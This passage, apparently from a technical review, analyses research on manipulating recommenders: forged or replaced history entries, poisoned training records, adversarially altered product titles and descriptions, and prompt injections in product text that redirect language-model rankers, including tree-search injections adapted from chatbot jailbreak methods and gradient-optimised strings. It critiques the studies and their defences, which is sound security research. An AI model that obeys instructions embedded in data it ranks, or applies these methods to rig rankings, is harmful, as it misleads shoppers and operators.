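| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty | 13.9% | 33.5% | 19.6 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
| ML-1M | 16.5% | 36.0% | 19.5 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| ML-20M | 17.3% | 22.6% | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| LastFM | 15.2% | 29.6% | 14.4 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| Steam | 14.9% | 29.7% | 14.8 | 8.7 | 9.3 |

The starting rates suggest that the researchers again ranked each target against a small sample. In a catalogue of 12,101 beauty products, the average item can appear in only 0.08% of top-ten lists, far below the starting rate of 13.9%.

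The attack could also damage recommendations in general. On ML-1M, SASRec's top ten included the hidden next film for 79.0% of users. Changing two entries in histories that averaged 165 cut that share to 29.9%. The damage was greater than on the beauty data, even though ML-1M is much denser and Yue and colleagues conclude that dense datasets are generally more robust. The extra replacement in the ML-1M histories may account for some of the difference.

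### Training on mixtures of neighbouring items

Both defences alter the history during training so that the model relies less on any one entry. The first, Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling, replaces the vectors of about half the entries in each training history with random mixtures of their neighbours' vectors. An item's neighbours are the items whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with its own, plus the neighbours of those items. The mixture weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are never negative and add up to one. A lipstick's vector might become 60% of one neighbour's, 30% of a second's and 10% of a third's. The correct next item stays the same, so the model learns to make the same prediction when an entry shifts slightly.

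The second defence searches the whole catalogue for the most harmful mixture of items instead of using a random one. It starts with a weight of one on the true item and zero on every other item, then moves the weights three times in the direction that increases the loss. After each move, it sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The model then trains on both the clean and the altered history.

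Across all attacks meant to lower accuracy, worst-case mixtures reduced the change in NDCG by 34% on average and random mixtures by 29%. Against promotion attacks, worst-case mixtures reduced the rise of unpopular targets by 74% and of popular ones by 27%. In at least one case, random mixtures made a model easier to attack (NARM on ML-20M). Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. Worst-case training lowered NARM's average NDCG from 0.601 to 0.576 and hardly changed SASRec's or BERT4Rec's.

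It is unclear how well this protection would hold against a stronger attack, because the test used a fairly weak search. An attacker who has the model could try every possible replacement of one item. A nine-item beauty history has about 109,000 such replacements, which a computer can score quickly. The tested attack also used only substitutes that resemble the original item, but a real attacker may have no reason to do so, since people's browsing is varied anyway. The experiments tested only replacement, so they don't show how well the defended models would resist ten appended items.

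### Two meanings of "profile pollution"

In both of these papers, profile pollution means altering the user data given to a fixed model. The 2021 paper states explicitly that the attack needs no retraining. Later researchers used the same term for a different experiment.

*Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called INFAttack. The attacker adds one or two items to each user's training record before training begins. These edits would have no effect if the model kept its old parameters, so INFAttack is data poisoning.

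Du and colleagues point out that the ideal item found by gradient steps may not exist, and that the nearest real item may behave differently. INFAttack avoids this problem by considering every real item in the catalogue as a possible addition to a user's record. It uses an influence function to estimate how adding each item would affect the target's chances after refitting, and keeps the item with the largest effect.

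On ML-1M with NARM, INFAttack raised the share of users with the target item in their top ten from 14.0% to 46.7%. Du and colleagues report 31.6% for the 2022 replacement attack, but the two attacks may not have been tested under the same conditions, because all ten of their figures for the replacement attack on Locker are identical to those Yue and colleagues had published for a fixed model. Under INFAttack, the NDCG of items from the least popular fifth stayed at or below 0.014 in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, although Du and colleagues describe the attack as effective for unpopular items.

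Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) present an attack called CREAT in *Potent but Stealthy*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. CREAT overwrites entries in some users' training records. The researchers then refit the recommender and measure the target's exposure among all users. They contrast CREAT with data poisoning, which they consider impractical because it needs many fake profiles or access to many accounts. By the formal test, however, CREAT is also poisoning, even though the records belong to real people.

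CREAT's tests also give the attacker extensive access, allowing changes to the records of 10% of users, or 604 people on ML-1M and about 13,800 on ML-20M. By comparison, the 2021 poisoning attack used fake accounts equal in number to 1% of the users.

The ambiguity affects comparisons between attacks as well as the name. Su and colleagues use SimAlter and the 2022 replacement attack as baselines and measure both after refitting the model. The replacement attack then scores zero for BERT4Rec on beauty products, but this doesn't show that it fails against a fixed model, which it was designed to attack.

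### How CREAT chooses what to overwrite

CREAT trains a second model, the "masker", to pick which existing entries the target will replace. The masker learns from two rewards through reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out choices and shifts towards those that earn higher rewards.

The first, for "pattern inversion", rewards the masker for linking the target to many kinds of behaviour. One part measures how far the target's vector is from those of the items before and after it. A shampoo placed among unrelated products scores well, because the refitted model may then learn to recommend it after those products. The other part measures variety among the fragments of history that remain around the target, using the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two fragments with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so unrelated fragments (c = 0) score 0 and fragments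 with a similarity of 0.9 score about −1.7.

The second reward, for "distribution consistency", discourages changes that make a history look unusual. It compares the original and altered histories, both as a whole and in short runs of items, using optimal transport, which measures how much effort it takes to turn one distribution into another. The masker first trains on the attack reward alone. The second stage adds a penalty when an altered history differs from the original by more than a threshold, and the size of the penalty adjusts to how badly the two rewards conflict. Each of the masker's attempts is compared with others from the same group of 32.

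The table shows the share of users with the target in their top ten, for a target of middling popularity.

| Data and model | No attack | Best other method | CREAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML-1M, NARM | 1.7% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| ML-1M, BERT4Rec | 1.3% | 10.7% | 14.9% |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.3% | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.0% | 1.1% | 26.0% |
| ML-20M, NARM | 2.2% | 22.1% | 30.4% |
| ML-20M, BERT4Rec | 0.5% | 24.3% | 26.3% |

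Su and colleagues claim that CREAT improves on the best alternative by more than 20% on every measure, but the last row shows a gain of about 8% over a crude attack that adds the target and some popular items. CREAT's clearest advantage is with unpopular targets, where the earlier gradient methods did almost nothing. On ML-20M, it increased the share of users reached by such a target from zero to 9.5% with NARM and 15.0% with BERT4Rec.

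Keeping the attack inconspicuous limits its effect, as exposure rose further in every test that removed the consistency reward. These tests are hard to combine with the main results, though, because CREAT's own exposure rate for NARM was 1.6% on ML-1M and 56.3% on beauty products in these tests, compared with 14.3% and 15.0% in the main experiment.

The evidence that CREAT would escape notice is also indirect. The attack lowered the recommender's overall accuracy less than other attacks did, and the altered histories overlapped with the originals in a two-dimensional plot. Neither result shows whether a detector would catch the attack. Su and colleagues tested the 2022 worst-case training as a defence, on a dataset they don't name. The training cut CREAT's exposure by about 27%, compared with 39% to 51% for the replacement attack.

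### Who could write to a real history?

All four papers begin with the attacker already able to alter histories. They differ in how much access this involves.

| Paper | Knowledge of the model | Access to histories | Suggested route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yue and colleagues (2021), appended items | Top-100 lists from many queries | Read and add to a victim's history | Malware |
| Yue and colleagues (2022) | Parameters | Read and overwrite a victim's history | Forged requests or malware |
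| Du and colleagues | Model, training loss and training data | Add to every user's training record | Malware |
| Su and colleagues | Architecture and loss, or a surrogate | Overwrite entries in 10% of training records | None given |

Cross-site request forgery, the method used on YouTube in 2013, provides only part of the access that both test-time attacks need. A forged request can add a view to the victim's history, but browsers normally prevent the page that sent it from reading the site's reply. The attacker therefore cannot see the actual history, from which both attacks choose their items. Web injection has a similar limit. As Du and colleagues describe it, the attacker tampers with web pages sent over HTTP so that they make users visit chosen items. Encrypted connections now make this much harder.

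Replacing an item in a user's history requires more control than adding one, because the attacker would have to delete an old entry and put a new one in its place. A site may let users remove past views but not insert one at an earlier date. Yue and colleagues note that their method can also insert an item and then optimise it, which is closer to what a forged request could do.

Malware on the victim's device could read and write the interaction history, and so could someone who has stolen the account. Yue and colleagues explicitly exclude developing such malware from their study. An intruder with that much control might find it simpler to change the page the victim sees, although a polluted history would also affect recommendations on the victim's other devices. An employee with access to the operator's database is a more plausible attacker on training records than someone who infects thousands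 of phones.

The 2021 and 2022 experiments measure the recommendations immediately after the change. On a live service, each genuine click by the user pushes the forged entries further back until they drop out of the 50 or 200 entries that these models read. The experiments don't measure how quickly the effect fades, so an attacker might have to forge new entries every few days or every few minutes.

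## Laboratory attacks on item titles and descriptions

A seller can change a title without access to any user's history, and as often as the marketplace allows, but finding wording that works is difficult.

In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested altered item titles on four recommenders built on language models. They kept the recommenders' parameters fixed, so these are test-time attacks. The altered titles still describe products and contain no instructions to the language model.

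### Searching for a better title

The attack looks for the altered title t′ that solves

> maximise the average over sampled users of f(user's history, t′)

where f is the recommender's score for the item. One of the four recommenders, RecFormer, treats each item as a sentence and a user's history as a series of sentences. It can rank a whole catalogue, so the researchers measured exposure in its top-50 lists directly. The other three (P5, TALLRec and CoLLM) estimate how likely a user is to want one given item, so for them the attack tries to raise the average predicted probability.

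TextFooler, a method that other researchers designed to fool text classifiers, carries out the search as follows:

1. **Set a goal.** For RecFormer, the search stops once a new title raises exposure by five percentage points among a random 10% of users.
2. **Rank the words.** The search finds out which words in the title affect the score most and starts with those.
3. **List substitutes.** For each word, it takes up to 50 others with similar vectors.
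4. **Apply the constraints.** It rejects substitutes that are too far from the original in meaning or are the wrong part of speech, and any that shift the meaning of the whole title too much.
5. **Query the recommender.** It tries the remaining substitutes, keeps the one with the best score and moves on to the next word.

Three other methods use the same loop with different substitutes. BertAttack uses a language model to find words that fit the context, DeepWordBug introduces typing errors, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation.

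One target was a toy called "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park", which RecFormer showed to 1.11% of users. Exposure rose to 7.02% when TextFooler changed "People" to "Inhabitants", and to 7.01% with the misspelling "ePople". It rose to 4.96% with "P-eople" and to 3.26% with BertAttack's "Little joe".

### Large relative gains from a low base

The researchers used Amazon data on sports goods, beauty products and toys, and picked a random 10% of each catalogue as targets. The table shows average exposure in top-50 lists for RecFormer as released, before any training on these datasets. The last two columns are for sports goods.

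| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys | Queries per item | Words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% | – | – |
| Positive words added | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% | – | – |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% | – | – |
| DeepWordBug | 1.49% | 2.13% | 1.60% | 39 | 4.3 |
| PuncAttack | 1.14% | 1.65% | 1.24% | 53 | 2.9 |
| TextFooler | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% | 88 | 3.4 |
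| BertAttack | 1.37% | 2.71% | 1.38% | 142 | 2.8 |

On sports goods, TextFooler raised exposure from 0.282% to 1.547%, a relative gain of 448%. The average target reached about 550 of the 35,598 users, up from about 100. The search's goal was a title that reached more than 5% of users, and with an average of 1.547%, at most about three in ten targets can have met it.

Unlike tests of many of the history attacks, this test ranked targets against the whole catalogue. With 18,357 sports items, the average item appears in 0.27% of top-50 lists, almost exactly the targets' rate before the attack.

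Adding words such as "great" and "best" to the end of a title lowered exposure on two datasets and left it unchanged on the third. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that even this simple method can increase exposure to some extent, and it did for some individual items. Adding "good fantastic" to the end of the "Fun Park" toy's title, for example, raised its exposure to 1.51%. Asking GPT-3.5 for a more attractive title worked slightly better on average. Neither method used the recommender to choose words, which suggests that the large gains came from the search and not from more appealing language.

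The researchers call the changes subtle and hard to detect, based mainly on automatic measures of meaning and fluency. These measures can miss obvious problems. TextFooler's sports titles scored as slightly more fluent than the originals, but in another example TextFooler changed a children's "Smart Tablet" to a "Canny Table". That title's exposure rose from 0.76% to 7.68%, although a parent looking for a tablet would probably scroll past it. The experiments measured exposure and predicted interest, not sales.

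TextFooler raised TALLRec's average predicted probability of interest in sports targets from 4.0% to 10.9%. This is weaker evidence than a rise in exposure would be. The detailed results published for P5 and CoLLM are identical, so at least one set must be a mistake.

### Comparison with fake users

Zhang and colleagues also compared TextFooler with four data poisoning attacks, in which fake users rated the targets highly before the researchers trained RecFormer on each dataset. The random attack uses random filler items, and the bandwagon attack uses popular ones. Aush and Leg-UP use neural networks to generate profiles that resemble real ones. Both had access to 20% of the training data. In the table, "accuracy loss" is the relative fall in NDCG for users' own hidden items.

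| Attack | Sports: exposure | Accuracy loss | Beauty: exposure | Accuracy loss | Toys: exposure | Accuracy loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.289% | – | 0.449% | – | 0.422% | – |
| Random | 0.295% | 5.9% | 0.402% | 0.7% | 0.422% | 6.1% |
| Bandwagon | 0.299% | 6.0% | 0.421% | 5.0% | 0.434% | 4.5% |
| Aush | 0.283% | 5.3% | 0.430% | 1.8% | 0.382% | 11.4% |
| Leg-UP | 0.299% | 7.0% | 0.416% | 1.2% | 0.423% | 7.1% |
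| TextFooler | 1.074% | 6.3% | 1.886% | 4.6% | 1.725% | 2.1% |

On sports goods, the best poisoning attack raised the targets' exposure to 0.299%, barely above the starting rate, while TextFooler raised it to 1.074%. On beauty products, all four poisoning attacks reduced the targets' exposure.

The researchers also argue that fake users damage overall accuracy, while altered titles leave it almost unchanged. The table supports this for toys but not for beauty products, where three of the four poisoning attacks did less damage than TextFooler. On sports goods, all five attacks did about the same damage.

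TextFooler may reduce accuracy less than it appears to. Its results match those in another of the paper's tables, where the unattacked model has a lower accuracy. Compared with that model, TextFooler's losses are 1.9%, 3.2% and 0.8%. This changes the conclusion for sports goods but not for beauty products. On sports goods, the two versions of the unattacked model differ by 4.5%, so some of the apparent damage from fake users may be ordinary variation between training runs.

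The results for TALLRec and CoLLM support the argument better. The researchers measured the two models' accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores an item the user liked above one they didn't. In 23 of 24 comparisons, fake users lowered AUC more than TextFooler did. But both models were weak even without an attack, with an AUC between 0.56 and 0.59, only slightly above the 0.5 that guessing gives.

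The test also gave the poisoner few resources. On the toy data, 100 fake users had to promote 1,192 targets, or about 12 per account. When the researchers increased the number of bandwagon accounts to 1,000, about 5% of the number of real users, exposure rose only to 0.481% and the accuracy loss reached 7.3%. RecFormer may be especially hard to attack with fake users because it represents items only by their text and has no stored vector for each item that false ratings could move directly.

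### Fine-tuning, popularity and transfer

Training RecFormer further on each dataset ("fine-tuning") made the attack less effective. TextFooler's relative gain fell from 448% to 312% on sports goods, from 520% to 337% on beauty products and from 409% to 303% on toys. Fine-tuning also made the recommendations more accurate, so operators have a reason to do it anyway. However, TextFooler still raised the exposure of targets on a fine-tuned RecFormer from 0.72% to 4.56% on Microsoft's news data.

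Popular items gained more exposure than unpopular ones. Among beauty products, TextFooler raised exposure by 2.4 percentage points for the 150 most popular items and by 1.5 points for the 150 least popular. Three of the four attacks needed more queries for popular beauty products than for unpopular ones, although Zhang and colleagues state that popular items need fewer.

The researchers then tested titles designed for one recommender on another. Titles designed for CoLLM raised TALLRec's average predicted interest in sports targets from 10.4% to 12.2%, and titles designed for TALLRec raised CoLLM's from 58.7% to 62.5%. Titles didn't transfer between RecFormer and either of these models, and they performed worse than the original titles. For example, titles designed for TALLRec cut exposure on RecFormer from 0.20% to 0.09%.

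Zhang and colleagues conclude that titles transfer only between recommenders built on the same language model, since TALLRec and CoLLM both use LLaMA and RecFormer uses Longformer. This is plausible, but it rests on only one pair of recommenders that share a model. TALLRec and CoLLM also use almost the same yes-or-no prompt, which might explain the transfer just as well.

### A study in which altered titles did little

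In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same four text attacks and got much weaker results. They consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can see the recommender or the operator's prompt. Their attacker sees 20% of the interactions and can make a limited number of queries and open fake accounts.

The PUDA attack starts by guessing the recommender's prompt. A language model takes examples of users' histories and next items and generates instructions that could have produced them. The attacker scores these instructions on a surrogate, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the real recommender, which uses a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The attacker then combines and varies the best instructions, and repeats the process until the score stops improving.

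PUDA then alters both the target's title and the training data. GPT-4o rewrites the title in the style of popular items or items the surrogate often recommends, while staying close to the original meaning. For example, "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" became "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". PUDA starts each fake user's history with a popular item, then adds items that keep the history similar to real ones, choosing from candidates that include the targets.

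The table shows the hit ratio in top-50 lists for the five least popular items in each dataset. In the columns marked "both", the attacker also added fake users, numbering 2% of the real users. The four older attacks used random fake profiles.

| Attack | Beauty: text | Both | Goodreads: text | Both | Steam: text | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.032% | – | 0% | – | 0.084% | – |
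| TextFooler | 0.016% | 0.024% | 0.059% | 0.056% | 0.106% | 0.116% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.032% | 0.045% | 0.019% | 0.038% | 0.127% | 0.130% |
| PuncAttack | 0.024% | 0.032% | 0.066% | 0.055% | 0.127% | 0.147% |
| BertAttack | 0.020% | 0.024% | 0.038% | 0.047% | 0.095% | 0.121% |
| PUDA | – | 0.093% | – | 0.066% | – | 0.164% |

Altering titles alone gave no real gain on beauty products and small gains on games and Goodreads books. Adding fake users improved the result in 10 of 12 comparisons, but TextFooler and PuncAttack did better without them on books. PUDA had the highest rate on beauty products and games, and tied with PuncAttack's text-only result on books.

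All of these effects are tiny. If PUDA's results are read as shares of users, its best beauty result is about 37 of 40,226 people, up from about 13. The average item in a catalogue of 54,542 products appears in 0.092% of top-50 lists, so PUDA raised very unpopular products to roughly average exposure. On Goodreads, its result of 0.066% is about four people.

The two studies' results on fake users differ less than their conclusions suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, fake users changed RecFormer's exposure rates by less than 0.05 percentage points. Adding random fake users to altered titles had a similarly small effect in the 2026 study. The results differ mainly on text attacks. TextFooler gained 0.8 points on a fine-tuned model for sports goods in one study and at most 0.06 points in the other.

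Several differences could account for this:

- **Retraining.** Zhao and colleagues trained the recommender on the altered titles before measuring their effect. Their text-only figures therefore combine poisoning with any test-time effect, and training may have taught the model to handle titles that would have misled it before.
- **The recommender's task.** RecFormer reads a title and scores it. The 2026 surrogate learns to write out the title of the next item, and the recommender it imitates appears to work in the same way. An odd title might raise an item's score in the first design but be something that the second would rarely write.
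- **Guidance.** The 2024 search checked every change on the recommender that it was attacking. The 2026 study used the same published code for the older attacks, but it is unclear which model's scores guided them.
- **Popularity.** The 2024 targets were a random sample, while the 2026 targets were the five least popular items. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the least popular targets gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points from TextFooler in 2024.
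- **Size of the sample.** With only five targets per dataset, one unusual title can change the average considerably.

### Does the search need the recommender's scores?

A third study, *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), gives some support to the idea that guidance from the recommender matters. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested RecFormer and three other recommenders that represent items by text alone. On beauty products, conventional TextFooler put unpopular targets in RecFormer's top 50 for only 0.12% of users. The 2024 search method, which they ran separately under the name TextRecAttack, did so for 2.94%. TextRecAttack keeps the wording that does best on the recommender, whereas TextFooler appears to have run without this feedback.

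Wang and colleagues explain TextFooler's failure differently, arguing that changes to a few words are too small to affect a recommender, which encodes the text in several steps. That may be true of a random synonym, but it doesn't explain why a guided search that also changes words had about 25 times the effect on the same model. Like the 2026 study, this one put the altered text into the training data, so it can't show what either attack would do to a fixed model.

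### Rewriting whole descriptions

Sellers are free to rewrite their whole description, which gives them more options than swapping a few words. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, trained a language model to do this while holding the recommender fixed. In the first stage, the model learns to write in the style of the catalogue. The second stage adds a penalty for each sampled user:

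> max(0, the user's best score for any item − the target's score + λ)

With λ = 0.01, a user whose best item scores 4.8 and who gives the target 4.3 adds 0.51 to the penalty. A user for whom the target is already the best item adds only 0.01, so raising that score further can lower the penalty only slightly. The ordinary training loss for text still applies, which keeps the description readable.

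The table shows the target items' average position on Amazon book data, where a lower number is nearer the top of the list. The black-box attacker trains on a surrogate model built from the recommender's outputs.

| Recommender | Original text | Best word replacement | Rewritten by GPT-4 | Trained rewriter, white-box | Trained rewriter, black-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HybridMF | 543 | 512 | 579 | 366 | 385 |
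| AMR | 549 | 551 | 543 | 497 | 529 |
| UniSRec | 552 | 547 | 523 | 395 | 457 |
| FDSA | 550 | 547 | 550 | 515 | 540 |

The trained rewriter did best against all four recommenders, but its gains varied widely. FDSA, which relies more on item identifiers, changed least. Target items moved up on average in AMR's rankings but took no more of the top-20 places than before. In HybridMF, targets' share of the top-20 places rose from 11% to 56%.

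The starting positions and shares are consistent with a test on about 1,100 candidates, 100 of them targets, rather than the full catalogue of about 10,000 books. The researchers also rewrote all the targets, so the 56% figure is the combined share of about 100 altered books. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with the average error in HybridMF's predicted ratings rising from 0.76816 to 0.76821.

Word replacement also did poorly here, again without guidance from the recommender. Oh and colleagues aimed these attacks at a separate model that classified ratings as high or low, but on electronics the best one still raised the target items' share of HybridMF's top-20 places from 7% to 24%.

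The researchers also gave a larger language model, Llama 2, a few of the successful rewrites as examples. This method produced more fluent text and needed no further training. For electronics, it moved targets from an average position of 872 to 615, compared with 783 without examples. For books, it usually did worse than the trained rewriter.

Wang and colleagues' own attack, TextSimu, imitates the text of popular products. It finds the 50 popular items whose text is most similar to the target's, extracts their main keywords and asks several language-model agents with different personas to rewrite the target's text in that style. The agents then see whether the recommender shows the new version more often and discuss further changes.

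In one example, the attack rewrote the listing for a three-pack of Suave lavender soap to imitate the listing for an artisanal French soap. The new text described the Suave soap as handcrafted and made with a "meticulous quad-milling process", a detail taken from the French product. A marketplace could remove such a listing for making false claims, whatever its effect on the rankings. Oh and colleagues also found invented details in some of their rewrites, but argue that attackers care less about accuracy than about promotion.

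On beauty products, TextSimu put unpopular targets in the top 50 for 2.8% to 7.4% of users, depending on the recommender. The trained rewriter from the other study reached 0.9% to 5.9% in the same test. On office products, a much larger dataset, TextSimu reached 0.9% to 1.3%. Adding random fake users raised TextSimu's best result on beauty products from 7.4% to 9.9%, which agrees with the 2026 finding that text rewriting and fake users can reinforce each other.

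Cost was hardly an obstacle to fluent rewrites in these tests. TextSimu reached 6.4% on RecFormer with a small, freely available two-billion-parameter model, close to the 7.4% it reached with GPT-4o mini. Better language models will probably make such rewrites even cheaper.

### Correcting and detecting altered text

The simplest defence is to correct the title before the recommender processes it. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to fix spelling, grammar and word-substitution errors in the altered titles. Across the three datasets, the corrections removed 77% to 94% of the exposure gained through character changes, but only 3% to 35% of the exposure gained through word changes.

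GPT-3.5 corrected both "ePople" and "P-eople" to "People", which returned the toy's exposure to its original level. But the title "Canny Table" didn't show that the product was a tablet, and GPT-3.5 changed it to "Canine Table". Exposure barely fell, from 7.68% to 7.56%. An operator could instead check the title against the product's photo, category or earlier titles, but the researchers didn't test this.

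Overall accuracy barely changed with the defence in place. However, the researchers appear to have corrected only the altered titles. An operator wouldn't know which titles had been altered and would have to process the whole catalogue, including brand names and model numbers that look like errors.

Wang and colleagues propose a detector called RewriteDetection. It prompts a language model with the first part of a description to write the rest several times. If the original ending closely resembles the generated ones, a language model probably wrote it. The detector also checks whether the original ending gets the item recommended much more or less often than the generated endings do, and combines the two results into one score.

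On beauty products, the detector caught 92.5% of TextSimu's descriptions, and 94.8% of the listings it flagged were TextSimu's. If the test used equal numbers of altered and honest listings, the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the honest ones. At the same rates, in a catalogue of 9,247 products with nine altered listings, it would catch eight or nine of them and flag about 465 honest ones. Many honest sellers now also use language models to write their descriptions, which could increase the number of false alarms.

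A detector trained on known attacks may also miss new ones. *GuardAgent* (2026) addresses this problem with a newer detector of the same name, which uses a language-model agent. The paper tests the detector on six text attacks and on DrunkAgent, the attack on agents' memory, to see whether it keeps working as attack methods change.

### What a seller could observe

The 2024 search requires measuring how each new title affects exposure across many users. For sports goods, one query covered about 3,560 users, so the 88 queries for an average item required more than 300,000 recommendation lists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large commercial system this way is difficult.

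A seller could try to collect the lists through fake accounts, but would need as many accounts as 10% of the real users, each with a believable history. That is ten times as many as in a typical poisoning attack with a 1% budget, and would remove the main reason that changing a title takes less effort. With a smaller sample of 100 accounts, an item with 0.28% exposure would usually appear in no list, so the seller couldn't tell a slightly better title from a slightly worse one.

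Some marketplaces might give sellers the information by reporting how often shoppers saw a listing. These counts would be close to the average that the search needs, but slower to collect and less exact. If 35,598 people each received one list a day, a typical sports item would appear in about 100 of the lists, and chance alone would often change that count by ten. An attacker testing one title a day would need almost three months for 88 queries, and prices, seasons and competitors would also change in that time.

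Working on a surrogate avoids most of these problems but has its own drawbacks. Oh and colleagues allow their black-box attacker up to 5,000 fake profiles with up to 50 interactions or queries each, for a maximum of 250,000. The attacker must also know what type of recommender the shop uses. For non-sequential recommenders, the method needs the predicted score for each item, which shops have little reason to reveal.

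A seller could most easily attack a shop that uses a publicly released recommender without further training. Zhang and colleagues got their main results on such a model. The seller could download it, use public reviews in place of customers' histories and run the whole search without querying the shop. If the shop had fine-tuned the model on its own data, the seller's copy would no longer match it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether titles designed on the public version still work after fine-tuning.

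## Attacks on language models that choose from a fixed list

Most of the recommenders in the title experiments score one item at a time, so a seller's wording can affect only that item's score. When a language model reads all the candidates in one prompt, the seller can use the item's text to instruct the model how to choose, as well as to describe the product.

Researchers usually study these attacks with a frozen-context test. They write a prompt containing a shopper's request and a short list of product texts, and record which products the model picks. Then they alter one of the texts and run the prompt again.

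The attack is possible because a prompt has no firm boundary between instructions and data. The model receives the operator's instructions, the shopper's request and the product texts as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Tags can mark where each product text begins and ends, but the model processes everything with the same parameters. It learns to distinguish instructions from data only through training examples, and it does so imperfectly.

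Editing a product's text is a test-time attack, like adding a page to a retrieval index, because it changes the shop's documents but not the model's parameters.

The operator can ask the model for a ranking in three formats. In pairwise ranking, the model compares two texts at a time, which could take 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates. In setwise ranking, it picks the best text from a small group, and the system repeats this to build an order. In listwise ranking, it reads the whole list and writes out the order.

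### Fixed instructions

The simplest attack adds the same prepared instruction to any text and needs no access to the model. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two such instructions, both of which rely on a marker placed in the attacker's text. The first replaces the model's task of judging relevance with looking for the marker, and the attacker has to know the ranking format to write it. The second keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the marked text counts as the most relevant, and the attacker can write it without knowing the format.

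Qian and colleagues used short passages from a standard set of web-search tests rather than products. They added an instruction to passages that were less relevant or ranked lower, then counted how often the model preferred them. The setwise and listwise tests used groups of four passages. With the redefining instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini chose the altered passage in all 4,096 pairs and in 4,088 of 4,089 sets, and ranked it first in 4,091 of 4,096 lists.

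A smaller test with real web pages gave much weaker results. For each of ten searches, Qian and colleagues took the top ten pages from Google, had a Llama 3 model rank them and added an instruction to the page it ranked last. Across 11 versions of the operator's ranking prompt, the page moved by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.75 to 2.25 places with the 70-billion-parameter one. Even the largest average shift, if entirely upwards, would leave a tenth-placed page around fifth. Whole web pages are usually much longer than the test passages, so the instruction may have been easier for the model to overlook.

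### Text refined by another language model

An attacker who can see the model's answers can improve the text by trial and error, and can use another language model to do this. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, adapted a method for getting round chatbots' safety rules. The attacking model writes several injections and tests each one on the recommender. It then analyzes the results and writes new versions of the more promising injections, forming a branching tree of attempts. Each attempt's score is the promoted product's average ranking score over two answers, since a single answer might rank the product highly by chance. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the promoted product went from usually ranking in the bottom half of the results to consistently ranking first.

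Jin and colleagues' method, CORE, avoids open commands to the model. As they describe it in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, it works as follows:

1. A language model receives the request, the candidate products and the ranking that the attacker wants, and writes an argument for that ranking.
2. The attacker adds the argument to the target's description and submits the whole list to the model under attack.
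3. If the resulting ranking isn't similar enough to the desired one, the language model revises the argument and tries again.

The argument can take the form of a shopper's reasoning or of a customer review that compares the product with its rivals.

Jin and colleagues collected 200 lists of ten products from Amazon's search in each of 15 categories, and always tried to promote the last product. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Without an attack, the last product never reached the top five, because the models largely kept Amazon's order. With the most effective form of argument, the last product reached the top five in 91.4% of cases and first place in 80.3%.

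A seller could carry out much of this attack without changing the live listing. Rivals' listings are public, so the seller could copy them into a prompt and directly query the same commercial model the shop uses. The shop would see only the final text, so the seller would avoid the hundreds of uploads that made the black-box image attack impractical. However, the seller would have to guess the shop's instructions to the model. The version of the attack that uses reviews also requires a fake review, which a marketplace could remove even if it worked well.

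### Strings optimised with gradients

With the model's parameters, an attacker can use gradients to search for the text. Jin and colleagues write the objective as

> minimise −log p(desired ranking | request, product texts)

where p is the probability that the model writes the ranking the attacker wants. A language model writes one token at a time, so p is the product of the probabilities of each token. Suppose the answer starts with the target's name, which is three tokens long, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. Their product is 0.171 and the loss is 1.77. If the altered text raises the first probability to 0.8, the product becomes 0.684 and the loss falls to 0.38. Most of the gain comes from the first token, because once the model has begun to write a product's name, it will nearly always finish it.

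Gradients describe gradual changes, but the search has to end in whole tokens, as it does with false histories. The gradient version of CORE starts with 20 exclamation marks, adjusts their vectors 2,000 times, sometimes with random noise to escape poor solutions, and converts the result back into tokens. The gradients of GPT-4o and the other commercial models aren't available, so Jin and colleagues ran the search on a surrogate, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, after giving it a few examples of the real model's rankings to imitate. The resulting strings then had to work on the commercial models. In categories such as beauty products and toys, they put the last product first in about 33% to 37% of cases, less than half as often as the written arguments did.

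Such strings are also easy to spot by their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. In CORE's tests, ordinary product descriptions and the reviews both scored about 30, while the optimised strings scored between 1,000 and 2,000.

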